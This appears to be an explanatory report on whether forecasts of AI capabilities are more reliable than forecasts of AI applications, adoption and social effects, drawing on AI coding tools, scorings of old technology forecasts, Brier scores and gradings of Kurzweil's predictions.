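# Are forecasts of AI capabilities more reliable than forecasts of how AI gets used?

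## Four things a technology forecast can predict

A technology forecast can predict what a technology will be able to do, what people will use it for, how fast it will spread and how it will change society. Governments and companies use such forecasts to plan research, regulation or investment, and people who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence use them to decide which safeguards to build first. A common claim is that people predict the first of these fairly well and the other three much less well. If this claim is right, a forecast of next year's AI test scores deserves more trust than a forecast of who will use AI and for what purpose.

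To test the claim, we need to separate four things a forecast can predict. A *capability* is something a technology can do, such as reach a certain score on a test or run as a working prototype. An *application* is a purpose for which people use a capability. *Adoption* is how many people or organisations use an application, how much they use it, and by when. A *social consequence* is a change in work, politics, health or daily life that results from that use. Each depends on the one before it, because nobody can adopt an application that does not exist, and an application that nobody adopts changes very little. We call forecasts of applications, adoption or social consequences "use forecasts" because they all concern what people do with a technology.

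### One example, from test score to hiring

AI that writes computer code has now been through every stage of the chain. In July 2021, researchers at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, introduced Codex, a language model trained on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) measured its capability with a new benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. The benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short programming problems. The model reads a description of what a piece of code should do and writes the code, and automatic tests check whether it works. With one attempt at each problem, Codex solved 28.8%, while the earlier general-purpose model GPT-3 solved none. When Codex had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one to succeed, it solved 70.2%. Even a capability forecast therefore has to specify details such as the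 number of attempts allowed. Someone who predicted in 2020 that a model would solve half of such problems by the summer of 2021 would have been right if the model was allowed 100 attempts at each problem, but wrong if it was allowed only one.

Almost at once, a version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers while they work. The test score did not determine what the product would be, and which tasks programmers hand over to AI is still a separate question from what AI can do. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large yearly survey. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of developers who work with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Lack of trust may be part of the reason. In Stack Overflow's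 *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and fewer than 7% trust it for important decisions at work.

Adoption has been fast. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share of developers using any AI tool at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Fewer use AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with less supervision. The same article gives 31% in 2025 and 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. The share of projects is lower still. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives an estimate that 15 to 19% of projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, showed traces of coding agents in October 2025. A forecast that most programmers would use AI by 2025 would therefore have been right, but the same forecast about agents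 would have been wrong, though perhaps by less than a year.

These percentages are also less reliable than they look. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which republishes the series, warns that respondents chose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own channels. In 2026, Stack Overflow also changed the question and how it identifies professional developers. A HumanEval score can be ambiguous too, but anyone with the model can rerun the test.

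*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month to compare employment across occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026 and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the economy as a whole.

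Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the study, that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. The evidence for AI is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. But the gap shrinks once the researchers account for education, part of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. Coding tools cannot fully explain the gap, because it remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations.

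Suppose someone predicted in 2021 that AI coding tools would make it harder for young programmers to find a first job. Five years later, even with millions of payroll records, it is still unclear whether the prediction was correct. Computing the score on HumanEval, by contrast, took roughly an afternoon. Some of the apparent difference in reliability between capability forecasts and use forecasts may come from how easy they are to check.

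### Muehlhauser's version of the claim

In the 2014 post *Futurism's Track Record*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, compares futurists' predictions with what he calls elite common sense, or roughly what educated and influential people believe at a given time. He writes that elite common sense almost always badly underestimates what will become technically feasible. Futurists tend to be "far more accurate" about feasibility, as long as their predictions do not grossly violate known physics, but they are often too optimistic about timing. Like everyone else, they "show little ability to predict" the long-term social consequences of technologies, or which feasible and successfully prototyped things will make commercial sense or become popular products.

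"Far more accurate" compares futurists with elite common sense on feasibility, not futurists' accuracy on feasibility with their accuracy on consequences. He separately remarks that futurists are weak on consequences and products, and he gives no number for either. Still, if futurists have real skill on feasibility and little on consequences and products, they are better at forecasting capability than use, which is the claim to be tested.

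"Feasible" is also an easy standard to meet. Someone who predicts that flying machines are possible, without giving a date, can be proved right but never wrong. For technologies whose feasibility was still open in 2014, Muehlhauser looked at which way opinion was moving among well-informed people. His example is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He thought that very few intellectual elites believed it feasible in 1955, that many more did by 1980, and that the trend favoured the early believers. That may be a reasonable way to form a view, but it means that some of the futurists' predictions were counted as successes before anyone had shown the technology to be feasible.

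Muehlhauser called his claims "impressions", formed by tracking down old predictions and reading histories of invention. He said that a systematic survey would be nice but expensive, and asked whether anybody wanted to write a PhD thesis on the subject. One reader offered airships as a supporting example. According to this reader, the idea dates from the late seventeenth century and the first prototype flew in the mid-nineteenth, but almost everyone who wrote about what airships would do in war and travel was wrong, because the answer depended on details such as the strength of the frame and wind drag. Another reader cautioned against relying on such examples, because people who don't choose old predictions systematically end up studying those that were right or spectacularly wrong.

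By 2019, Muehlhauser had looked for the systematic evidence himself, at the grantmaker then named Open Philanthropy. He found a few studies that scored large collections of old forecasts and commissioned another. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reports that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them about forecasts ten or more years ahead, mainly because of how people word forecasts and how others score them. These problems do not show that the 2014 claim is false, but they left him still without a good test of how far ahead people can forecast.

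### Four senses of "reliable"

"Reliable" can mean several things. Most people probably have in mind the *hit rate*, the share of scored forecasts that the scorers judge to have come true. Forecasters can get a high hit rate by making easy forecasts, such as Muehlhauser's example that the world's population will be larger than 5 billion in ten years.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the forecasts come true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them happen. Muehlhauser points out that someone who is right half the time should be judged very differently if they claimed 90% confidence than if they claimed 50%. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without any insight, for example by giving heads a 50% chance before every toss of a fair coin.

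A forecaster can also be free of *bias*, meaning that the errors do not fall consistently in one direction. Someone who dates five inventions five years too early and another five five years too late has no bias, despite getting every date wrong. Muehlhauser's futurists are biased, since they tend to be right that a thing can be done but expect it too early. Bias may be the least harmful kind of unreliability, because a reader who knows about it can correct for it.

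*Omissions* are important developments that no forecast on the list mentioned. A hit rate cannot reveal them, because it covers only forecasts that somebody made. One reader of the 2014 post considered omissions futurism's worst failing and gave home computers, the web and antibiotics as examples. Another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers and something like a search engine in a 1946 magazine story. A later commenter objected that magazines printed so much science fiction that one could find a match for almost any invention. Whether a development counts as an omission therefore depends on whose forecasts are on the list, and a list long enough to omit nothing would be too long to be useful.

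A forecaster can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 names ten surprising developments in AI coding for 2026, gives each a 10% chance, and sees one happen. Her hit rate is only 10%, but her calibration is perfect. A colleague names ten safe developments, gives each a 60% chance, and sees all ten happen. His hit rate is 100%, but his calibration is poor because he should have been far more confident. If what turns out to matter is a fall in first jobs for 22-year-olds, and neither of them mentioned it, neither score will reflect the omission. Forecasts of capabilities could likewise be more reliable than forecasts of use on one measure but not on another. Forecasters might foresee the right capabilities but date them all too early, or get every use on their list right but leave off the important one.

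### Why the answer matters for threat models

A *threat model* describes who could cause which harm with a technology, and by what steps. Developers use it to choose safeguards. The practice comes from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). AI companies now use it too. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to developing threat models to identify severe risks from its most advanced systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) distinguishes threat models from risk models in general on the grounds that the word "threat" implies someone is making the threat. A fall in hiring, even a severe one, has no attacker behind it, so a threat model doesn't cover it.

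In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) begin with an actor, a target and a means of attack. For each combination, they estimate how many such actors there are, how many attacks each attempts in a year, how likely the steps of an attack are to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. A more capable AI system may well raise the chance that an attack succeeds, but how many people attempt one depends on human behavior. Murray and colleagues criticize AI companies' safety policies for setting thresholds for capabilities rather than for the risks themselves, and argue that analyses of capability alone often miss how attackers behave.

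A simpler formula, which Murray and colleagues quote from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, makes the join between capability and use easy to see:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The probability that the capability exists is a capability forecast. The probability of misuse is a use forecast, about a use the developers did not want, and the probability of harm is a forecast of its consequences. Because the formula multiplies these probabilities, a good estimate of one does not make up for a bad estimate of another. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters put the probability that the capability exists between 80% and 100%. That range can change the final answer by a quarter at most. If they can only place the probability of misuse between 0.2% and 20%, the final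 answer can change by a factor of 100, and a more precise capability forecast will hardly help.

The invented numbers can't show whether real forecasts of misuse are that much worse than real forecasts of capability. That would take evidence from actual forecasts. The formula also leaves out misuses that nobody thought of, because it only gives the probability of a scenario that somebody has already written down. Nobody prepares safeguards against those unforeseen misuses either.

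## How an old forecast is turned into a score

To score an old forecast, a researcher has to decide what the forecaster meant, find out whether it happened, and choose how close the forecast must be to count as correct. Each decision can change the score. Carie Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), the study Muehlhauser commissioned, explains her decisions in unusual detail and includes the spreadsheets behind them. It covers only forecasts made ten or more years ahead and doesn't separate forecasts of capability from forecasts of use, but it shows the problems that anyone comparing the two would face.

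### Choosing and checking the forecasts

Muehlhauser picked 17 documents. He explains in his notes for Open Philanthropy that he looked for authors who seemed to have put real effort into their forecasts and who wrote for demanding readers, such as government agencies. One turned out to contain no forecasts of its own. The other 16 include Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*, a 1964 report by the American research institute RAND, two NASA studies of space technology and several United Nations reports. Mullins and her team extracted 769 forecasts from them and judged 761 specific enough to check.

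Forecasters often use vague words such as "soon" and "significant", so the team gave each a fixed definition. "Soon" means within one to five years, "significant" means more than 15%, and "substantial" means more than 30%. The team treated statements that something "will" happen or is "likely" as predictions that it would happen, and left out statements that used "may" or "could". This makes the scoring consistent, but a forecaster who thought an event was likely gets the same score as one who was certain.

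The analysts then looked for at least two independent sources on what had happened. They checked 435 of the 761 forecasts (57%) and dropped the rest because they ran out of time or could not find good enough evidence. Only 22% of the 435 needed no interpretation, and 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot. For example, RAND's experts had predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. The analysts took this to mean machines that begin and complete complex tasks without a human asking them to, and marked the forecast wrong.

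### When a forecast counts as a success

A forecast's *lead time* is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. Mullins counts a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the forecast date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 has a lead time of ten years, so it succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. For a 30-year forecast, the margin is nine years on either side. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, Mullins uses that range instead.

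Whether a forecast event counts as having happened depends on the wording of the forecast. Her example is the flying car. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because somebody had developed one by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not. In this report's terms, the first is a capability forecast and the second is an adoption forecast. A technology must exist before it can become commonplace, so for any given technology and date, an adoption forecast like this one can't be more likely to come true than the matching capability forecast. Some of the apparent advantage of capability forecasts may therefore come from this logical relationship rather than from the forecasters' skill.

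That advantage can disappear when timing counts, because a capability can arrive earlier than forecast. In 1964 RAND's experts predicted that ion engines, which propel spacecraft by expelling charged atoms, would become available in 1984. The Soviet Union was already using them on satellites in 1972. The forecast was 12 years off and the rule allowed six, so it counts as a failure, even though RAND was right that ion engines were feasible. Forecasts were often right about the event but wrong about its timing. After removing 12 extreme cases, Mullins had 423 forecasts for her statistical tests. The event happened at some point in 236 of them, but on time in only 152.

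The rule also produces some odd results because it treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. Muehlhauser's notes for Open Philanthropy cite a 1975 forecast about which antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The analysts scored it as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Another forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women would be in work in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the analysts scored the forecast as wrong because the share had reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thinks others could rescore its forecasts by better rules.

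### What a random guess would score

A hit rate means little without something to compare it with. Mullins imagines an event that is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, which is the longest lead time in her data (36 years) plus the largest timing error (23 years). If the lead time is *t* years, the window for success is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, so a random guess succeeds with probability

P(success) = (1 + 0.6*t*) / 59

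This gives 12% for a 10-year forecast and 32% for a 30-year forecast. The average over lead times from 1 to 36 years is 21%. But every forecast in the study had a lead time of at least 10 years, and the average over 10 to 36 years would be 25%.

Overall, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%, which is better than the random-guess baseline. Expert opinion had a hit rate of 16%, below the baseline, so Mullins is too generous when she concludes that every forecasting method beat a random guess. Her test shows only that the low rate could be bad luck. The baseline is also rather artificial, since many predicted events never happen, and Muehlhauser does not find it convincing.

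### Results by method and subject

Two of the seven methods had fewer than ten forecasts each, too few to judge. Among the other five, extending measured trends did best, with a hit rate of 48% (38 of 80). Trend analysis without numbers reached 41%, computer models 38%, and scenario exercises, which work through possible sequences of events, 30%. Expert opinion did worst, at 16% (10 of 61). Almost all the expert forecasts came from the RAND report, which used the Delphi method. In this method, as described in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

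The 16% may therefore reflect one panel in 1964 more than experts in general. RAND's panel expected a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000. It is unclear whether these were failures to predict capability, since the missions also depended on whether governments would pay for them.

The results by subject bear more directly on the question:

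| Subject | Successes | Forecasts checked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56 | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 47 | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 7 | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 17 | 91 | 19% |

Technology did about twice as well as the economy. To see whether chance could explain this, we can use a two-proportion test, which divides the gap between two hit rates by the typical size of gap that chance alone would produce. If both groups had the same underlying hit rate, the best estimate of it would be 64 successes out of 219, or 29.2%. Then

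z = (0.367 − 0.187) / √(0.292 × 0.708 × (1/128 + 1/91)) ≈ 2.9

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, only about four times in a thousand. So this looks at first like good evidence that people predict technology better than they predict what happens in society.

The successes add up to 152 when Mullins groups them by method, but only 147 when she groups them by subject. If all five missing successes were about the economy, z would fall to about 2, which is borderline. The test also assumes that the forecasts are independent, and some clearly aren't. A 1979 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, predicted each region's share of world output in 2000. It predicted 16 to 20% for the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, but the true figure was about 2%. Because the shares have to add up to 100%, overestimating this one meant underestimating at least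 one other.

The forecasting methods differed too. Of the economy forecasts, 53% came from scenario exercises, 37% from models and only 10% from quantitative trends. This mix probably doesn't fully explain why only 19% of the economy forecasts came true. If they had done as well as the average for their methods, about 35% would have come true (0.53 × 30% + 0.37 × 38% + 0.10 × 48%). But these averages include the economy forecasts themselves, which make up about 48 of the 133 scenario forecasts. The low average for scenarios may be due to how many of them were about the economy, or the economy may seem hard to forecast because so many of the forecasts about it used scenarios. Mullins says she would need a larger sample to find out.

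A more basic problem is that the "technology" and "economy" groups don't correspond to capability and use. The technology group includes RAND's forecast that nuclear rocket propulsion would be available in 1984, which is about capability. It also includes the forecast that teaching machines would be in general use by then, which is about adoption, and the forecast that automatic translation would improve worldwide communication, which is about a social consequence. All three failed. This mixing is normal in the field. The National Research Council's definition of technology forecasting covers both a machine's performance and its "rate of diffusion". Many of the economy forecasts are about national output or incomes and have little to do with any particular technology.

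Demographic forecasts did slightly better than technology forecasts, although the difference could easily be due to chance. This result would be surprising if human behaviour were always harder to predict than machines, because birth rates and migration depend on the decisions of millions of people. But population changes slowly, and most of the people who will be alive in ten years are alive already. Perhaps a forecast's accuracy depends on how quickly its subject changes and how well people have measured it, whether or not it involves human choices.

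### The effect of lead time

Mullins also worked on an earlier study, which covered only technology. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. They also observed that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they could not explain why from their data. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a larger follow-up in 2012 checked 1,055 technology forecasts and again found the short-term ones more accurate.

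The effect seems to vanish in the 2018 study, but it may be hidden because the window for success widens as the lead time grows. The hit rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for anything longer. By the formula above, a random guess would succeed 12% of the time for a ten-year forecast and about 31% of the time, on average, for lead times between 21 and 36 years. The ten-year forecasts therefore did much better than guessing, while the longest ones did only slightly better. This is weak evidence because there were only 47 ten-year forecasts, but it fits the earlier finding.

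The two studies have conflicting findings about experts. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's later data, experts did worse than quantitative methods at both. Of the 58 events experts predicted, 19 happened at all, compared with 52 of the 78 predicted from quantitative trends.

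The studies agree that events came earlier than predicted about as often as they came later. This counts against Muehlhauser's 2014 impression that futurists tend to expect things too soon. However, the calculation leaves out events that never happened, because they have no timing error. It therefore omits the worst cases of optimism, such as the base on the Moon, which is now more than 40 years late.

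### Scoring probabilities

A hit rate treats every forecast as a plain yes or no. When forecasters state probabilities, the usual measure is the *Brier score*. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. In the version now common for yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

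Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better, with 0 perfect and 1 the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI model will pass a certain medical exam, 60% that most hospitals will use it within two years, and 30% that doctors' pay will then fall. Only the first happens. Counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and the score is their average, about 0.16. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

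Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but a worse 0.30 if she says 100% to look decisive. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to improve his score with unjustified certainty.

The scorer checks calibration separately, by grouping forecasts by their stated probability and counting how often the events in each group happened. Brier did this for 85 forecasts of rain. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so the forecaster was overconfident. A good Brier score also requires the ability to tell occasions when an event will happen from those when it won't. Statisticians, including Siegert (2016) in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, call this resolution.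 A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance before every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

Scorers can rarely use these methods on old forecasts, because the forecasters seldom stated probabilities. When they did, Mullins counted 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen and 40% or less as a prediction that it wouldn't, and excluded anything in between.

### What can distort a comparison of capability with use

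One kind of forecast may be harder than the other. Suppose half of the events in a set of capability questions happen, but only 5% of those in a set of use questions do. Someone who knows only these two rates can answer 50% to every capability question and 5% to every use question. Their Brier scores will be 0.25 and about 0.05, so they will seem much better at predicting use. As Muehlhauser points out, people who forecast sport or the weather may get better scores than people who forecast new social movements simply because they have more data. A fairer comparison would measure how much each set of forecasts improves on a simple method, such as extending the past trend.

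Forecasts of use are also likely to look further ahead than forecasts of capability made on the same day, because a capability has to exist before people can use it. If the use forecasts do worse, the extra years may be the reason. The scorer could compare only forecasts with similar lead times, but might then have few forecasts about the later effects of a new technology.

When a forecast is worded vaguely, its score depends on how analysts interpret it, and they can end up scoring an adoption forecast as a capability forecast. RAND's panel predicted that by 1984 the use of "personality-control drugs" would be widespread and widely accepted. This is an adoption forecast, although it is listed under demographics. The analysts took the phrase to mean mood stabilisers, found that France had registered lithium in 1961, and scored the forecast as 23 years out. They had checked when such a drug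 became available rather than when many people took it, the same distinction as in the flying-car example. Another RAND forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that this could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

The choice of which forecasts to score can make either kind look more reliable. A scorer who drops vague forecasts may drop more about use than about capability, and the remaining use forecasts may be about things governments already count, which are perhaps easier to predict. Forecasters also choose which questions to answer. Muehlhauser's notes for Open Philanthropy quote a 2017 paper by Bo and colleagues, who warn that people tend to choose questions they find easy or know a lot about. Comparing people only on questions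 they all answered helps to identify the better forecaster, but it doesn't make capability questions and use questions equally hard.

How far off a numerical forecast can be depends on the scale of measurement. A test score cannot go above 100%, so a forecast of 80% can be too low by at most 20 points. The number of users or a company's revenue has no such limit in practice, and a forecast can easily be too low by a factor of ten. This makes errors hard to compare in AI surveys that ask about both test scores and revenue. Expressing both errors as percentages doesn't fully solve the problem, because the test score still has a ceiling. It may be better to measure how often the true value fell inside the range that forecasters thought likely.

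Mullins's spreadsheet has rows only for forecasts that somebody made, so finding omissions requires a different kind of study. A researcher would have to list the most important uses of a technology today and then search the old documents for each of them. The result would depend on who made the list and how closely an old forecast had to match, but it could show whether forecasters who got the capabilities right had missed what people would do with them.

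## Scorings of twentieth-century forecasts

### Inventions and their effects

George Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, tested the common claim directly by comparing predictions that Americans made during those fifty years with what happened afterwards. Predictions about the effects of technological changes were significantly less accurate than predictions about the changes themselves.

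This is more direct evidence than the gap between technology and the economy in Mullins's study, because Wise's two groups are fairly close to capability and use. But "significantly" only means that chance would rarely produce a gap this large. The summary of the study doesn't give the gap's size, and even a small gap can be significant if there are enough predictions. If about 42% of all predictions came true and there were 100 of each kind, the gap would need to be about 14 percentage points to pass the usual significance test. With 1,000 of each kind, five points would be enough.

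We should also expect some gap even if the forecasters understood effects very well, because an invention usually has to exist before it can have any effects, as with Mullins's flying cars. Suppose 45% of the predicted inventions arrived, and the forecasters were right about the effects of 80% of those. Then only 36% of their predictions about effects came true (0.45 × 0.80), so they would look worse at predicting effects than inventions, even though they were much better at judging what an invention would do than whether anyone would make it work. To find out whether people misjudge effects, a scorer would have to look only at the inventions that arrived.

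Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. Overall, fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were "in the process of fulfilment" by 1976. That standard is generous, since the oldest predictions had had more than 80 years to come true, and Mullins would have marked many of the late ones wrong.

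### Some fields are easier than others

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*, one of Mullins's sources, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the list.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how eight experts independently rated each innovation from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 that it hadn't happened yet. A 4 meant that the prediction was simply wrong, and a 5 that the expert wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. An innovation counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This threshold is quite strict, since a forecast with seven 2s and one 3 would average 2.125 and fail.

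About 45% of the innovations passed. Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, and they gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations at roughly even odds, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser converts those odds into probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the 100 likelier innovations should each have had a probability above 83%. If Kahn and Wiener gave every one of them 90%, their Brier score would be

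0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

That is much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to everything. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which a "great likelihood" could be as low as 65%. Giving every innovation that probability would produce a score of 0.29, still slightly worse than 0.25. Kahn and Wiener might have objected to any score, because they wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks the lists are predictions anyway, and it is hard to read them otherwise.

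Accuracy varied a lot by field. Albright sorted the innovations into nine fields, including transport, health, materials and defence. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in each of the other fields. Albright thinks this is because the technologies behind computers and communication were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, and continued to. Greater capability made more complex applications possible, and lower costs allowed more people to experiment and contribute, which helped keep the trend going. If this is right, a steady trend should help with forecasts of use as well as capability, since price strongly affects whether a business buys a computer.

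Muehlhauser lists the four innovations that the panel rated best and the four that it rated worst. Here they are sorted by what they predict:

| Innovation expected by 2000 | Panel's rating | What it predicts | Computers or communication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide | Top four | Capability | Yes |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Top four | Adoption | Yes |
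| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Top four | Application | Yes |
| Many different applications for lasers | Top four | Application | No |
| Human hibernation for months or years | Bottom four | Capability | No |
| Nuclear explosives for mining, power and other purposes | Bottom four | Application | No |
| Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence | Bottom four | Capability | No |
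| Human hibernation for hours or days | Bottom four | Capability | No |

Three of the four best forecasts are about use, and three of the four worst are about capability, the opposite of what the common claim suggests. But these eight were chosen for their extreme ratings, and the other 92 could show the opposite pattern. The two hibernation forecasts are also nearly the same, and satellite broadcasting is arguably a capability. So we can't tell from the table which type did better overall, but it does count against a simple rule such as "believe the capability forecasts and ignore the rest". Someone who followed that rule in 1967 would have expected people to hibernate and ignored the forecast that businesses everywhere would use computers.

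Among the eight forecasts, accuracy varies slightly more with field than with type. Three of the four most accurate forecasts are about computers or communication, and none of the four least accurate are.

Military forecasts show a similar difference. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, scored forecasts about 2020 that various authors published in the 1990s. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, reports that ten experienced military technologists judged them 76% true on average. The average was 87% for "informational" technologies, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, and 65% for "physical" ones, such as weapons, armour and vehicles. This fits what Fye and colleagues found about computers and robots.

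Kott says that the forecasts were about qualitative capabilities, such as whether some tank munitions would be laser-guided. The study therefore can't show whether capability is easier to predict than use, but it does show that accuracy can differ widely between fields when every forecast is about capability. The 76% may also be partly due to easy wording. "Some tank munitions" could be a single model, and the forecast didn't cover how many armies would buy it. Armies also pay for the technologies they expect to need, which may help such forecasts come true.

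Kott thinks numerical forecasts could be even easier. He combined the performance of weapons from bows to tanks into one measure, based on how much energy a system can direct at a target for its weight. From 1300 until the 1830s the measure doubled about every 60 years, and since then it has doubled about every 15. This is the kind of steady trend Albright recommends looking for. However, Kott fitted the curve after the fact, so it doesn't show that anyone in 1830 could have predicted the tank, or how armies would use it.

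### One futurist, many hit rates

Ray Kurzweil is an inventor and futurist who argues that technological progress is accelerating. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he made long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Several people have graded them, with very different results.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier divided the predictions into 108 and called 89 of them "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct, for a total of 94%.

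Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to check statements from the book. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that nine people made 531 assessments of 172 statements, about three per statement. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated only 30% true or weakly true.

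Dan Luu, a programmer who in 2022 scored well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia, gave the harshest grades. He counted four of 59 predictions by Kurzweil as correct, or 7%. His set differs slightly from the one behind the 86% figure because it mixes predictions for 2009 and 2019 with some older ones, but the later dates can't explain the whole difference.

| Graders | Predictions graded | Share judged right |
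|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108, for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171, for 2009 | 30% |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% |

### Why the graders disagree

Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of words such as "ubiquitous" and "routinely". Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 cables would be disappearing as the parts of a computer came to communicate wirelessly. Armstrong's desk was full of cables, but he graded the prediction weakly true because wireless equipment had become more common. Luu, looking at much the same facts, marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually or sometimes Y, or that it is Y at least once. Most technologies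 that exist satisfy the last reading.

Vague wording matters when comparing forecasts of capability and use, because forecasts of use depend on it more. Armstrong later had 34 volunteers grade 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. They disagreed most about whether computers had become so common that a student's lack of one was "rarely an issue". But capability forecasts use vague words too, and people may disagree about whether a translation is "effective".

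Armstrong tried to reduce the problem with written instructions. In *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), he told the volunteers to imagine reading each prediction in 1999 and ask whether believing it would have helped them. They were to give no credit for ambiguous statements that only seemed right in hindsight, but not to mark statements down for being trivial. He also allowed two extra years, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. The Youtopia volunteers had nearly the same instructions, except that they could choose which statements to grade, and their total was still 12 points lower.

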